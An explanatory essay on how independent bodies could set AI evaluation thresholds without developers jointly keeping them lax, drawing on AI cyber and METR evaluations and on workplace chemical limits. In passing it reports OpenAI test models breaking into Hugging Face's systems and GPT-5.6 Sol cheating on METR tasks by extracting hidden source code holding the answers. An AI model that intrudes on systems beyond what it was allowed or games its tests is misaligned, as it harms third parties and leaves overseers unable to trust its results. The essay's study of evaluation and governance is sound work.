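# Independent bodies that set AI evaluation thresholds, and how to stop the regulated companies from setting them lax together

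## What AI evaluation thresholds are and who sets them

An evaluation threshold is the test result at which an AI model counts as dangerous enough to require safeguards, delay or a ban on release. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, test new models for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. They promise stronger precautions for models that cross a stated threshold, but each company currently sets its own. An independent standards body could instead write the tests and set the thresholds for every developer. It would need the companies' expertise, as well as a way to stop them from using their influence to settle on thresholds that none of their models would cross.

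A threshold is lax if it lets through models whose expected harm to the public outweighs the gain from releasing them. A threshold can also be too strict and keep a useful, harmless model off the market. But developers have a commercial reason to prefer lax thresholds.

### From a feared harm to a pass mark

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes how evaluators set a threshold. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, wrote the paper before taking its present name in February 2025. Evaluators start from a harm, such as a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and trace how a model could contribute to it, which the institute calls risk modelling. They identify an ability along that path that attackers now lack, build a test for it, and choose a cutoff score. The final step is to decide what the developer must do once a model scores above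 the cutoff.

Evaluators often cannot test the harmful act itself because doing so would be dangerous, so they use a stand-in. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives two examples of bad stand-ins. A quiz on pathogens may measure general knowledge of microbiology and miss the skill of making a weapon. A "capture the flag" exercise, in which the model must find a string of text hidden in a computer system, may reward puzzle-solving more than the ability to carry out real attacks.

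A low score is also weak evidence of safety. Testers may have used poor prompts or left out software tools that a determined attacker would supply. The AI Security Institute conceded that it had a long way to go before it could claim to draw out anything near a model's full ability.

### Capability, risk and coverage

People use the word "threshold" for different things. A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as guide a science graduate through making a known chemical weapon. A risk threshold is a limit on harm that combines how likely the harm is with how bad it would be. As an invented example, if a model gives criminals a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing £10 billion of damage, the expected harm is £10 million a year. Safeguards that block nine in ten attempts would cut that to £1 million without changing what the model can do.

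In the procedure the Frontier Model Forum describes, a company first checks whether a model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the company adds safeguards and then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The second judgement is harder to check from outside. In *Safety Frameworks and Standards*, Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues (2025) compared five developers' frameworks with international risk management standards. They found that the companies often don't explain why they chose a given threshold or how a test result translates into the likelihood and severity of harm.

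The third kind of threshold only determines which developers the rules cover. A law may apply to developers whose training runs use more than a stated amount of computing power, or whose yearly revenue exceeds a stated sum. Computing power is a rough proxy for capability, and the AI Security Institute has described using it to pick out models worth testing, while acknowledging that it could miss dangerous ones. A revenue threshold spares small firms the paperwork. Crossing either threshold makes a company subject to the rules but does not show how dangerous its models are.

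### One test, three possible pass marks

In April 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, on a simulated attack called "The Last Ones". The attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance of a corporate network to complete control of it, and the institute estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, which no model had done before, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

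A later saved version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 attempts in May, according to Tokenfeed's *An AI just passed every cyberattack test Britain could design*, a weaker source than the institute's own account of the April test. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the later version also solved a simulated attack on an industrial control system in 3 of 10 attempts, which the April version had failed to do.

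The institute set no pass mark for this test. The three marks below are illustrations of what a standards body might choose.

| Pass mark | Claude Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview, April | Newer checkpoint, May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the steps, on average | Above (16 of 32) | Above (22 of 32) | Above (at least 19 of 32) |
| Any completed attack | Below | Above (3 of 10) | Above (6 of 10) |
| Half of attempts completed | Below | Below | Above (6 of 10) |

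(The "at least 19" is arithmetic: six finished attacks contribute 192 steps, spread over ten attempts.)

The same test therefore catches three models, two or one, depending on the threshold. Technical knowledge alone does not settle which threshold is right. The argument for "any completed attack" is that an attacker can run the model repeatedly against many targets, so three successes in ten are plenty. The argument for "half of attempts" is that the simulation is easier than most real networks, so an occasional success overstates the danger. A developer whose model succeeds in 3 out of 10 attempts has an obvious incentive to favour the second argument.

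Less visible choices, such as the number of attempts, matter nearly as much. If each attempt is independent, a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent will, by luck, succeed five or more times in about 15 per cent of ten-attempt tests. A model with a true rate of 60 per cent will have fewer than five successes in about 17 per cent of them. Under the "any completed attack" mark, a model that succeeds one time in ten will show no success in 35 per cent of ten-attempt tests and 73 per cent of three-attempt tests. A company that wanted a model to stay below the mark could therefore ask for fewer attempts without changing the mark itself.

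Another is how many tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) the model may use on each attempt. The institute allowed 100 million, and performance was still rising at that limit, so a lower limit would have given the same model a lower score.

The test also covers only attacks on weakly defended systems, because the simulated network had no human defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The AI Security Institute concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company systems once it had access to the network, but could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. Even ten successes in ten attempts would not have answered that question.

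### The developers' own frameworks

Anthropic published the first version of its framework in September 2023. Governments and companies endorsed the practice at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where the main statement on company frameworks was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. At the same summit, 27 countries and the European Union acknowledged that governments have a significant role in defining thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company frameworks later served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

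The thresholds themselves remain the companies' own, and two of them show how much that involves.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (8 July 2026) contains a threshold for AI systems that automate AI research. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the earlier rate (two years' progress in one), plausibly because of automated research. If models used to become 9 times more powerful in a year, measured by the computing power and efficiency behind them, a doubled rate would make them 81 times more powerful (9 × 9).

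An earlier wording of the definition left it unclear whether the doubling referred to the capabilities of models or the productivity of researchers, and Anthropic (2026) settled on capabilities in a revision of 2 April. The choice affects whether the company appears to have crossed the threshold. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's estimate that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the previous rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Staff with access to the best internal model put their own productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI, but these self-reports came from informal polls and interviews and deserve little weight as measurements.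 Taken at face value, they would put the company far above a threshold based on productivity, while the estimate for capabilities is too uncertain to show whether the rate has doubled.

Anthropic itself then decided whether it had met its threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, the reviewers agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on what it expected from future models, and that a day earlier it had judged its newest released model to be below the threshold, with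 some uncertainty. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall pace, but both relied heavily on judgement.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a threshold for the most dangerous level of hacking ability, which it labels "Critical". OpenAI explained in August 2026 that a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The threshold contains no numbers, so OpenAI has to judge case by case how many systems count as "many" and how well defended a "hardened" one must be.

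That wording led to a dispute in July 2026, after OpenAI models under test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One expert quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) thought that on a plain reading the models had met the Critical standard. The phrase about all severity levels left room to disagree, and OpenAI did not answer Fortune's question. OpenAI first said that it could not rule out the Critical level for a different model, Astra. Its *Path to Astra* of 1 September then said that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. By then the company was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

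Self-set thresholds can bind. Both companies eventually declared that a model had crossed a threshold, somewhat to their own disadvantage. But in each case the same company wrote the threshold, held most of the evidence, decided when a model had crossed it and could revise the wording afterwards. Some of Anthropic's revisions have loosened earlier promises. Anthropic acknowledges part of the problem, writing that it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold.

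Google DeepMind also has its own framework. Ziosi and colleagues note that Google makes its internal AGI Safety Council responsible for managing the risks, much as OpenAI relies on its own Safety Advisory Group and Anthropic on its own Responsible Scaling Officer.

Government testers can give a second opinion on a model, but they cannot overrule the company. The AI Security Institute has said that the science is too young for its tests to certify a model as safe. It says its long-term aim is to define in advance which results would count as above a threshold, which was not done in the 32-step example. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that the US administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves, and that the public learns about the risks mainly from those companies.

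### Four kinds of body, and three jobs

Several kinds of organisation could take over some of this work. An industry forum is a group of companies that share methods and publish advice. The Frontier Model Forum, the one for leading AI developers, described its 2025 report as an account of current practice, because no prescribed standards existed. A formal standards organisation, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), writes documents by consensus for anyone to adopt, and usually cannot punish those who ignore them. ISO reviews its standards every five years, which is slow for a field where one model's score on a hacking test can double in a month.

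A self-regulatory organisation is run and paid for by an industry, and it makes and enforces rules for its members, often with oversight from a government agency. The AI industry's planned standards body would borrow from this model. A public agency is part of the government and has the powers the law gives it. The AI Security Institute is a public body, but it can't block a release.

What an organisation does matters more than its label. Miles Brundage, in *Standards, Incentives, and Evidence*, argues that governing advanced AI takes a shared account of what is safe enough, a reason for companies to comply, and proof that they do. For thresholds, this means someone has to write the standard, test models against it, and impose consequences for bad results. Different organisations can do these jobs. Brundage would prefer that the American government and the EU agree on standards with experts'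 help and fine violators, while outside assessors and protected whistleblowers supply evidence. Insurers could add pressure by charging careful companies less.

Separating the jobs helps, but it isn't enough. An honest tester who applies a lax threshold will still report that the model passed. A strict threshold does no good either if the developer chooses the tester and can ignore the result. Licensed private verifiers, for instance, would take over much of the testing, but somebody would still have to tell them what counts as failure.

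The companies themselves have begun to ask for common rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and evaluators embedded inside the companies. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* reports that OpenAI wants leading developers to adopt shared capability thresholds and to prove their safeguards adequate before crossing each one. OpenAI has also suggested a yardstick that combines perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with other tests. The suggestion may be a good one, but OpenAI is one of the companies regulators would assess with it.

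Outsiders would struggle to devise a rival scale. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in 2025 that few outside organisations could rigorously assess advanced models, and that the companies' internal teams knew their own systems best. METR could estimate Anthropic's pace only because Anthropic invited it in and shared unpublished data, some of which the company then redacted from the published findings. Most of the people who know how to write a good test have ties to the developers, so a standards body would lose their expertise if it excluded them, but admitting them without restrictions would let the regulated companies' own employees choose the pass mark.

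## How AI companies can arrive at lax thresholds together

AI companies can end up with thresholds that are too weak without being reckless or discussing it with each other. A strict threshold delays their products, and they bear most of the loss from that delay, while most of the harm it prevents would have fallen on other people.

### Who pays for delay and who suffers the harm

In an invented example with three companies, a strict threshold would cost each company 6 in delayed sales (the unit could be hundreds of millions of pounds). It would also reduce expected harm by 30. Without the threshold, each company would bear 2 of that 30 through lawsuits and lost customers, and the public would bear the other 24.

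| | Each company | All three companies | The public | Society as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of delay under the strict threshold | 6 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Harm under the lax threshold | 2 | 6 | 24 | 30 |
| Gain or loss from choosing the lax threshold | +4 | +12 | −24 | −12 |

Each company gains 4 from the lax threshold, while society as a whole loses 12. The example ignores customers, who also lose when a useful model arrives late. If they lost more than 12 from the delay, the strict threshold would be a mistake. The companies' preference depends on how much of the harm they bear. If courts made each of the three companies bear more than 6 of it, or more than 60 per cent between them, they would all prefer the strict threshold.

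A shared standard does not remove this incentive, and it can leave the public worse off than no standard at all. Suppose that each company sets its own threshold, and that hospitals, banks and other cautious customers prefer strict ones. Whatever its rivals do, a company gains 7 in business from these customers by being strict and loses 6 through delay, so each company chooses the strict threshold. But once all three are strict, none has an advantage, and each is 4 worse off than if all had stayed lax.

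A common lax standard would free the companies from this contest. Customers would have no reason to prefer one of three models with the same certificate. The European Commission objected to a similar arrangement among German carmakers, who had agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust gas better than the law required.

Rivalry can also make companies less careful. If customers can't judge safety and buy whichever model arrives first, a company that delays alone loses business, so they all stay lax. A shared strict standard would help, because no company would lose business to its rivals by following it. The case for a common standard is strongest where customers can't see differences in safety or don't care about them. An industry may write a fairly strict standard itself if it expects the government to step in otherwise.

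### Six ways to loosen a threshold

A standards body that announced an absurdly high pass mark would attract criticism, but it has less visible ways to get the same result.

- The test can be a poor stand-in for the harm, or contain too few hard tasks to separate a very capable model from a fairly capable one.
- Testers can put little effort into drawing out a model's abilities, for example by testing only the public version, whose safeguards make it refuse dangerous requests.
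- The scoring rule decides what counts as a success, including how to treat partial answers and cheating.
- The pass mark can sit just above the score of the best current model.
- Exemptions can leave out models that a company uses only internally, or small updates to a model that has already passed.
- The body can fail to revise the threshold when new evidence shows that a weaker model is already dangerous, or when better software tools let the same model do more.

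In a June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR was estimating the model's "time horizon", the length of software task that it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. The model cheated often, and METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer.

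| How METR counts a cheating attempt | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

If a standards body had set its threshold at 40 hours, or one working week, GPT-5.6 Sol would have been below it under METR's standard rule and above it under the other two. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, which is a reason to count the attempt as a failure. But an attacker wouldn't care how the model got its result, and finding a hole in the test is itself a kind of hacking skill, so there is also a reason to count it as a success. Discarding the attempts avoids this disagreement, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would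 have been most informative.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It applied its usual rule and published the alternatives, so nothing suggests that it chose a figure to suit OpenAI. A committee, however, might pick the rule after seeing the results, and it would then be deciding whether that particular model passed.

The choice of test added to the problem, because only five of METR's 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it*. A handful of disputed attempts can therefore change the estimate a lot. METR still judged that the model fell short of OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement, but it based that judgment on the long-term trend in AI progress and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

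### Agreement, imitation and dependence

The companies could agree on a weak threshold, for example by settling the pass mark among themselves before a committee meets. They could also converge without any contact, if each company reads its rivals' published rules, sees that the one with the loosest rules has not suffered for it, and loosens its own. The resulting threshold may be the same, but only an agreement leaves evidence such as messages and witnesses.

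A threshold can also be lax even when everyone who votes on it is honest, because the companies hold most of the evidence and expertise. METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much an outside evaluator can depend on a company. OpenAI gave METR good access, including the model's unedited reasoning and a version of the model without the usual guardrails. In return, METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the published account.

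METR understood informally that this review covered only confidential information, and the review did not lead it to change its conclusions. But OpenAI would have had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight. It also learned of some of the model's misbehaviour only because OpenAI chose to share reports of internal incidents. If a later model seemed better behaved, METR would need deep access to the company's systems to tell whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection.

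Different safeguards work against each of these routes to a lax threshold.

| Route to a lax threshold | Safeguards that can reach it | Safeguards likely to miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Open agreement between companies | Antitrust law, records of meetings, protection for whistleblowers | Disclosure of members' shareholdings |
| Convergence without contact | A majority of unaffiliated members, published reasons, a minimum set by government | Antitrust law, which usually requires proof of an agreement |
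| Dependence on company data and experts | The body's own testers, held-out tests, a legal right to the companies' data | Voting rules, because unaffiliated members would still see only the companies' evidence |

Government oversight can help with all three, but only if the government has its own evidence. If a regulator approves a threshold based on the same company data, its approval is little more than a formality.

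### Commitments that depend on rivals

The best documented changes in AI are ones that companies made separately and in public. Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The company argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do useful safety research.

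OpenAI had already written a similar condition into its 2025 Preparedness Framework, which says the company may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to confirm first that the risks have changed, to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, to check that adjusting its requirements does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to remain more protective than the other developer.

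The companies' reasoning has some merit, because a second company's safeguards will stop fewer crimes if criminals can already use an equally capable model that has no safeguards. How many fewer depends on whether the two models really are equally useful to criminals, and OpenAI would make that judgment about its own model.

Such clauses could also trigger one another. For example, three companies might each have safeguards that block 95 per cent of attempts at misuse. If one company let its safeguards weaken to 50 per cent, a rival that had promised only to remain more protective could drop to 60, and the last company could then point to two weaker competitors instead of one. OpenAI's check on overall risk is meant to prevent this, but it relies on OpenAI's own estimate.

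The changes Anthropic and OpenAI made show competitive pressure, but they are not evidence of collusion. Both companies published their changes and gave their reasons. A binding standard could relieve the competitive pressure, because a company that complied would know that its rivals had to comply too. But the companies' representatives on the committee that writes the standard would be under the same pressure.

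### Limits for workplace chemicals

The closest precedent for AI thresholds is the list of limits on chemicals in workplace air published by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), which is a private association despite its name. ACGIH describes its "threshold limit values" as levels at which nearly all workers can breathe a substance day after day without ill effects. After Congress created the US workplace safety regulator in 1970, the agency turned almost the entire 1968 list into law. It did much the same with a newer list in 1989, but a court overturned that rule in 1992. Many other countries based their own limits on the ACGIH list.

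The members of the committee that set the limits were unpaid, and in the late 1980s its yearly budget was $30,000, most of which went on travel. The committee had few independent sources. Companies had most of the information on how their chemicals affected people, and no law required them to share it.

Castleman and Ziem (1988), in *Corporate Influence on Threshold Limit Values*, investigated where ACGIH's limits came from. They read the published justifications for every chemical on ACGIH's 1986 list (fewer than 600) and noted where these relied on unpublished reports, letters or phone calls from companies. They looked for the originals in a government archive and used the replies to requests that New Jersey's health department had sent to ACGIH and 17 companies. They also read the committee minutes they could find.

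Unpublished company information was important for 89 limits and the only basis for another 15, a total of 104, or more than one in six. Castleman and Ziem could find written copies of far less than half of this information, so outside scientists could not check the rest. Deciding what counted as "important" took judgement, and they acknowledged that other experts would have produced a slightly different list.

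The minutes showed that, from the early 1970s, the committee regularly gave company employees the main responsibility for drafting limits on their own employers' products. In a later article, *American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists*, Castleman and Ziem (1994) counted more than 40 Dow Chemical products that the committee had assigned to one Dow toxicologist, Theodore Torkelson. Two DuPont employees had handled 20 DuPont products. ACGIH listed such people as consultants and stressed that they did not officially vote. But denying a company a vote would have changed little while its employee still wrote the draft, because a typical meeting covered 20 to 30 substances and the unpaid members had little time to find studies that a drafter had left out.

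The limit for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastic, stayed lax for years. In 1961 Torkelson reported effects in animals at 100 parts per million (ppm), and he recommended a limit of 50 ppm. The committee's limit was 500. In the mid-1960s it proposed a cut to 50, on the advice of a scientist at the oil company Esso. Its chairman, Herbert Stokinger, then met 50 company representatives in Pittsburgh, who told him that, based on industrial experience, 50 ppm might be too low. Torkelson himself advised waiting for more experience, and the committee postponed the change.

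The committee settled on a limit of 200 ppm for vinyl chloride in 1971. In 1974 the public learned that workers exposed to the gas had died of a rare liver cancer, and that it had caused similar tumours in animals at 50 ppm. The government set a limit of 1 ppm that year. According to Castleman and Ziem, the industry met it and soon resumed its growth. The committee reduced its own limit to 5 ppm in 1977, more than a decade after its first proposal.

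Company scientists supplied both the evidence for a stricter limit and the pressure against it. Without them, the committee might never have heard of the danger, but including them let the companies decide when the evidence was good enough.

For dimethyl sulfate, which had caused cancer in rats, the committee set a limit ten times as high as Germany's. The member responsible worked for DuPont, the only American manufacturer. DuPont had supplied an unpublished study of 143 workers as evidence that the substance was safe for people, but the study did not follow up workers who had left or retired. The committee's 1976 guidelines on animal carcinogens also disregarded cancers that appeared only at high doses, which exempted dioxane and trichloroethylene, both important to industry.

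### Did the limits protect workers?

A suspicious procedure can still produce a good limit, so Roach and Rappaport (1990), in *But They Are Not Thresholds*, checked the limits against the studies that ACGIH cited. They looked for studies of people that recorded both how much of a chemical each group had breathed and how many of its members had fallen ill or suffered irritation. They found usable data on 158 groups and 70 substances in the 1976 edition of ACGIH's justifications. For the 1986 edition, they looked only at studies of exposure at or below the limit, and found data on 72 groups and 29 substances.

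Among people exposed at or below the limits, 17 per cent had suffered adverse effects in the 1976 data and 14 per cent in the 1986 data. These rates are hard to reconcile with a promise to protect nearly all workers. Roach and Rappaport also compared ACGIH's claims for 28 substances with the original studies, which had reported adverse effects below the limit for 21 of them.

The percentages need some care because many groups contained only about ten people and some of the effects were as mild as an irritated nose. But leaving out irritation and drowsiness hardly changes the result, with about 14 or 15 per cent of people in the remaining groups still affected.

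Roach and Rappaport also found that the limits closely matched the exposures in the workplaces and experiments studied, and concluded that the committee had mostly chosen levels industry could already achieve. This evidence is weaker than the injury figures because researchers tend to study very poisonous substances at low concentrations, so limits based purely on health would also have matched the exposures to some degree. Stokinger's writing supports Roach and Rappaport's conclusion more directly, since he had praised "realistic" limits based on industrial experience for avoiding wasteful over-engineering.

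Stokinger defended the limits in 1988, writing that in more than 40 years no one had suffered serious harm while exposure stayed at or below them. Roach and Rappaport asked why, in that case, the committee had cut the limit for benzene from 100 ppm to 10 and the one for vinyl chloride from 500 to 5. Another former chairman, Hervey Elkins, hinted at "chicanery" by industry consultants. He had complained in 1975 that company representatives often recommended limits well above the levels at which their own plants took action.

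Paustenbach, Cowan and Sahmel (2011) later offered a more moderate defence in *The History and Biological Basis of Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemical Agents*. They called the early committees' approach reasonable and generally protective, and had little doubt that exposure limits had spared millions of people serious harm. They also noted that large American companies usually reduced exposure when they expected a stricter limit. But they conceded that the limits had never protected the most sensitive workers, because people considered protecting them too expensive or technically impossible.

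Both sides may be right, because a lax limit can be much better than none if companies would otherwise do nothing, but still allow harm that a stricter limit would have prevented at a modest cost.

By Castleman and Ziem's account, ACGIH first responded to the criticism by removing references to unpublished company information from its justifications, without reviewing the limits based on that information. For 85 per cent of the substances whose justifications it revised in 1991, the committee had not examined the limit itself in the previous five years. In 1993, Stephen Rappaport credited ACGIH for adopting formal procedures against conflicts of interest. Castleman and Ziem replied that members still did not have to disclose their consulting income, even to ACGIH.

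ACGIH later adopted stronger rules in its *Conflict of Interest Policy* (2000, revised 2007), which requires members and consultants to declare their financial ties every year and allows ACGIH to dismiss anyone who conceals a relevant one. Members may have to withdraw from a particular decision, and the public can comment on a proposed limit for about a year. But the declarations remain confidential and the committee still deliberates in private, so outsiders can't check whether the right people withdrew.

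This history is mainly one of dependence and conflicts of interest. Companies applied pressure together at the Pittsburgh meeting, but Castleman and Ziem did not find a secret agreement between them to keep the limits high. The limits also gave companies a legal defence. When a worker sued, the manufacturer could argue that it had believed its product safe because it expected exposure to stay below the accepted limit. In the invented example at the start of this section, a similar shared standard could reduce the harm each company bears from 2 towards zero, making the lax threshold even more attractive.

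An AI standards body with access to a model would have one advantage over the chemicals committee because it could run many capability tests in days or weeks, whereas a cancer caused by a workplace chemical may take decades to appear. Without that access, it would rely on unpublished company evidence, much as the committee did.

### When incumbents want strict thresholds

Established companies may also favour thresholds that are too strict, if these hurt competitors more. Suppose the strict threshold in the invented example would also keep out a fourth company, whose entry would reduce each existing company's profit by 5. Each of the three still loses 6 to delay, but now avoids 2 in harm and 5 in lost profit, so it prefers the strict threshold by 1. The public still gains from the reduction in harm, but if losing the fourth company costs society more than 12 overall, the strict threshold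 leaves society worse off.

*The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary on AI and antitrust law, argues that a leading developer that helps set a threshold can influence when a competitor's model reaches the market, so a rule against dangerous models can also hinder competing ones. It adds that large investors bring some of the companies' interests closer together. Microsoft, for instance, owns roughly 27 per cent of OpenAI. The commentary overstates how far the developers already share thresholds, since each still sets its own, and it argues from incentives without naming a model that a rival has kept off the market this way.

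The concern is still reasonable, because a fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue. A cost of 6 is 1 per cent of revenue for a company that earns 600 a year and 30 per cent for one that earns 20. Established developers already have testing teams and safety documents, so a rule that demands particular paperwork may cost them almost nothing extra. They could combine the two strategies by asking for a high pass mark on the dangerous abilities their own models have and for costly procedures that only newcomers lack.

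A company's support for a strict threshold is therefore weak evidence of whether the threshold is good. It is more useful to check whether the threshold would also delay that company's own next model, and whether a smaller developer could show the same level of safety more cheaply. Exempting small companies reduces the burden on newcomers, but a small company can also build a dangerous model. It may be better to give every developer the same threshold and have a public body pay for the tests that small developers can't afford.

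## Who sits on the body

A standards body needs members who understand the tests and don't lose money when a model fails them. Its rules must specify which ties to a regulated company disqualify someone, how many seats those companies get, who appoints and dismisses members, and who writes the first draft of a threshold.

### What counts as an affiliation

It is unclear how to treat a former OpenAI engineer who still owns shares, or a professor whose students depend on free computing time from Google. A body that asks only about current employers would count both as independent.

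An unaffiliated member should not own shares in a regulated company, receive funding from one, or have worked for one recently or work for one now. Each condition needs a precise rule, and the table gives one possible set, with illustrative periods and percentages.

| Tie | How it could affect a vote | Possible rule |
|---|---|---|
| Job | A strict threshold can delay the employer's products | Affiliated |
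| Shares or options | Their value depends on the company's success | Affiliated until the member sells them |
| Consulting, paid talks, company advisory boards | The company can stop hiring the member | Affiliated until three years after the last payment |
| Research grants | The member may need the company to renew them | Affiliated if a company pays for the member's own research, or for more than 5 per cent of the employer's budget |
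| Cloud credits (free computing time) | They can be worth as much as a grant | Treat them as a grant, at their market price |
| Family | The household gains or loses together | Treat a partner's job and shares as the member's own |
| Recent job | Former staff may keep friends, loyalties and deferred pay | Affiliated for three years |
| Promised job | A member may vote to please a future employer | Affiliated from the first talks about the job |

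These rules won't work if the list of companies is too short. Microsoft's shareholders, for instance, gain when OpenAI's models reach the market, because Microsoft owns part of OpenAI. But most pension funds hold some Microsoft shares, and a body that excluded everyone with such a pension would have few candidates left. It could exempt diversified funds, because their investors would gain little from a lax threshold. If a lax threshold raised one developer's share price by 2 per cent, someone with £500,000 in that developer's shares would gain £10,000, while someone with £500,000 in a fund that had put 1 per cent of its money into the developer would gain £100.

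Free access to models also needs an exemption, because nobody can test a model without access to it. The body could exempt access that a company gives solely for an evaluation, but count anything that members may use for their own research.

Consultants are harder to classify because their employer's name reveals little about who pays for their time. AARST (2026), an American association of radon specialists that writes standards for dealing with the gas, handles this by recording members' sponsors. It also recognises in its procedures that a member may represent an organisation other than their employer. Anyone can ask for this information.

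### Do financial ties change votes?

The best data on members' conflicts of interest come from drug regulation. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts for advice on whether to approve a drug, and members declare their ties to the drug's maker and to competing companies. Lurie, Almeida and colleagues (2006), in *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns*, studied 221 meetings of 16 such committees between 2001 and 2004. At least one voter declared a conflict of interest at 73 per cent of the meetings. Overall, 28 per cent of voters declared one, but only 1 per cent of committee members withdrew.

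Lurie and colleagues recalculated the votes from 76 meetings on particular drugs, leaving out voters with conflicts of interest. This made the margin less favourable to the drug at most meetings, but would not have changed the majority's verdict at any of them. They also found a weak relationship between some kinds of conflict and how people voted.

Both findings can be true at once. Suppose that on a committee of 12, the four members with ties vote 3 to 1 for a drug and the eight without ties vote 5 to 3 for it. The committee backs the drug by 8 to 4. Members with ties were more likely to support it (75 per cent compared with 63 per cent), but without them the committee would still have backed it by 5 to 3.

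This is only partly reassuring for AI thresholds. The recalculation removes people's votes but not the effect of what they said in the discussion. A vote on a drug also has only two outcomes, whereas a committee that sets a pass mark can choose any number, so a few company-friendly members could move the mark slightly without overturning a majority.

Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees*, used a much larger dataset of 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 committee members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She estimated how the odds of voting for the drug's maker varied with members' financial ties. The last column below converts her odds ratios into percentages, assuming that a member without ties would be 50 per cent likely to side with the maker.

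| Member's ties | Odds of siding with the maker, compared with a member without ties | Chance of siding with the maker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 50 per cent |
| To the maker and its competitors | 1.16 (could easily be chance) | 54 per cent |
| Only to the maker | 1.49 | 60 per cent |
| On an advisory board, only for the maker | 4.97 | 83 per cent |

An AI expert who consults for several developers can still be biased toward a lax threshold. When a committee votes on one company's drug, a competitor may gain if the vote fails, so a member's ties to different companies can create opposing interests. But a common AI threshold applies to every developer, so if they all profit from a lax one, each consulting tie gives the expert another reason to prefer it.

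Panels that define diseases are a closer parallel because they set thresholds, such as the blood pressure at which a person counts as ill. Lowering a threshold creates more patients and more customers for drug companies. *Expanding Disease Definitions in Guidelines and Expert Panel Ties to Industry* (Moynihan, Cooke and colleagues, 2013) examined 16 publications by such panels on 14 conditions common in the United States. Ten proposed widening a disease definition, one proposed narrowing it, and the effect of the other five was unclear. None of the 16 rigorously assessed the harm its changes might do.

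Fourteen of the panels disclosed their members' ties to industry. On average, 75 per cent of members had such ties, typically to seven companies. But too few panels were free of ties for Moynihan and colleagues to test whether independent panels would have decided differently. Panels may have widened some definitions because of good evidence that people just below the old threshold were also at risk.

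These studies can't show that money changed anyone's mind, because companies may hire experts who already like their products. Making members sell their shares should help if money changes their views, but not if they already held those views when companies chose them. A cap on members with ties to companies would reduce the bias in either case, at least until companies started to promote sympathetic candidates they had never paid.

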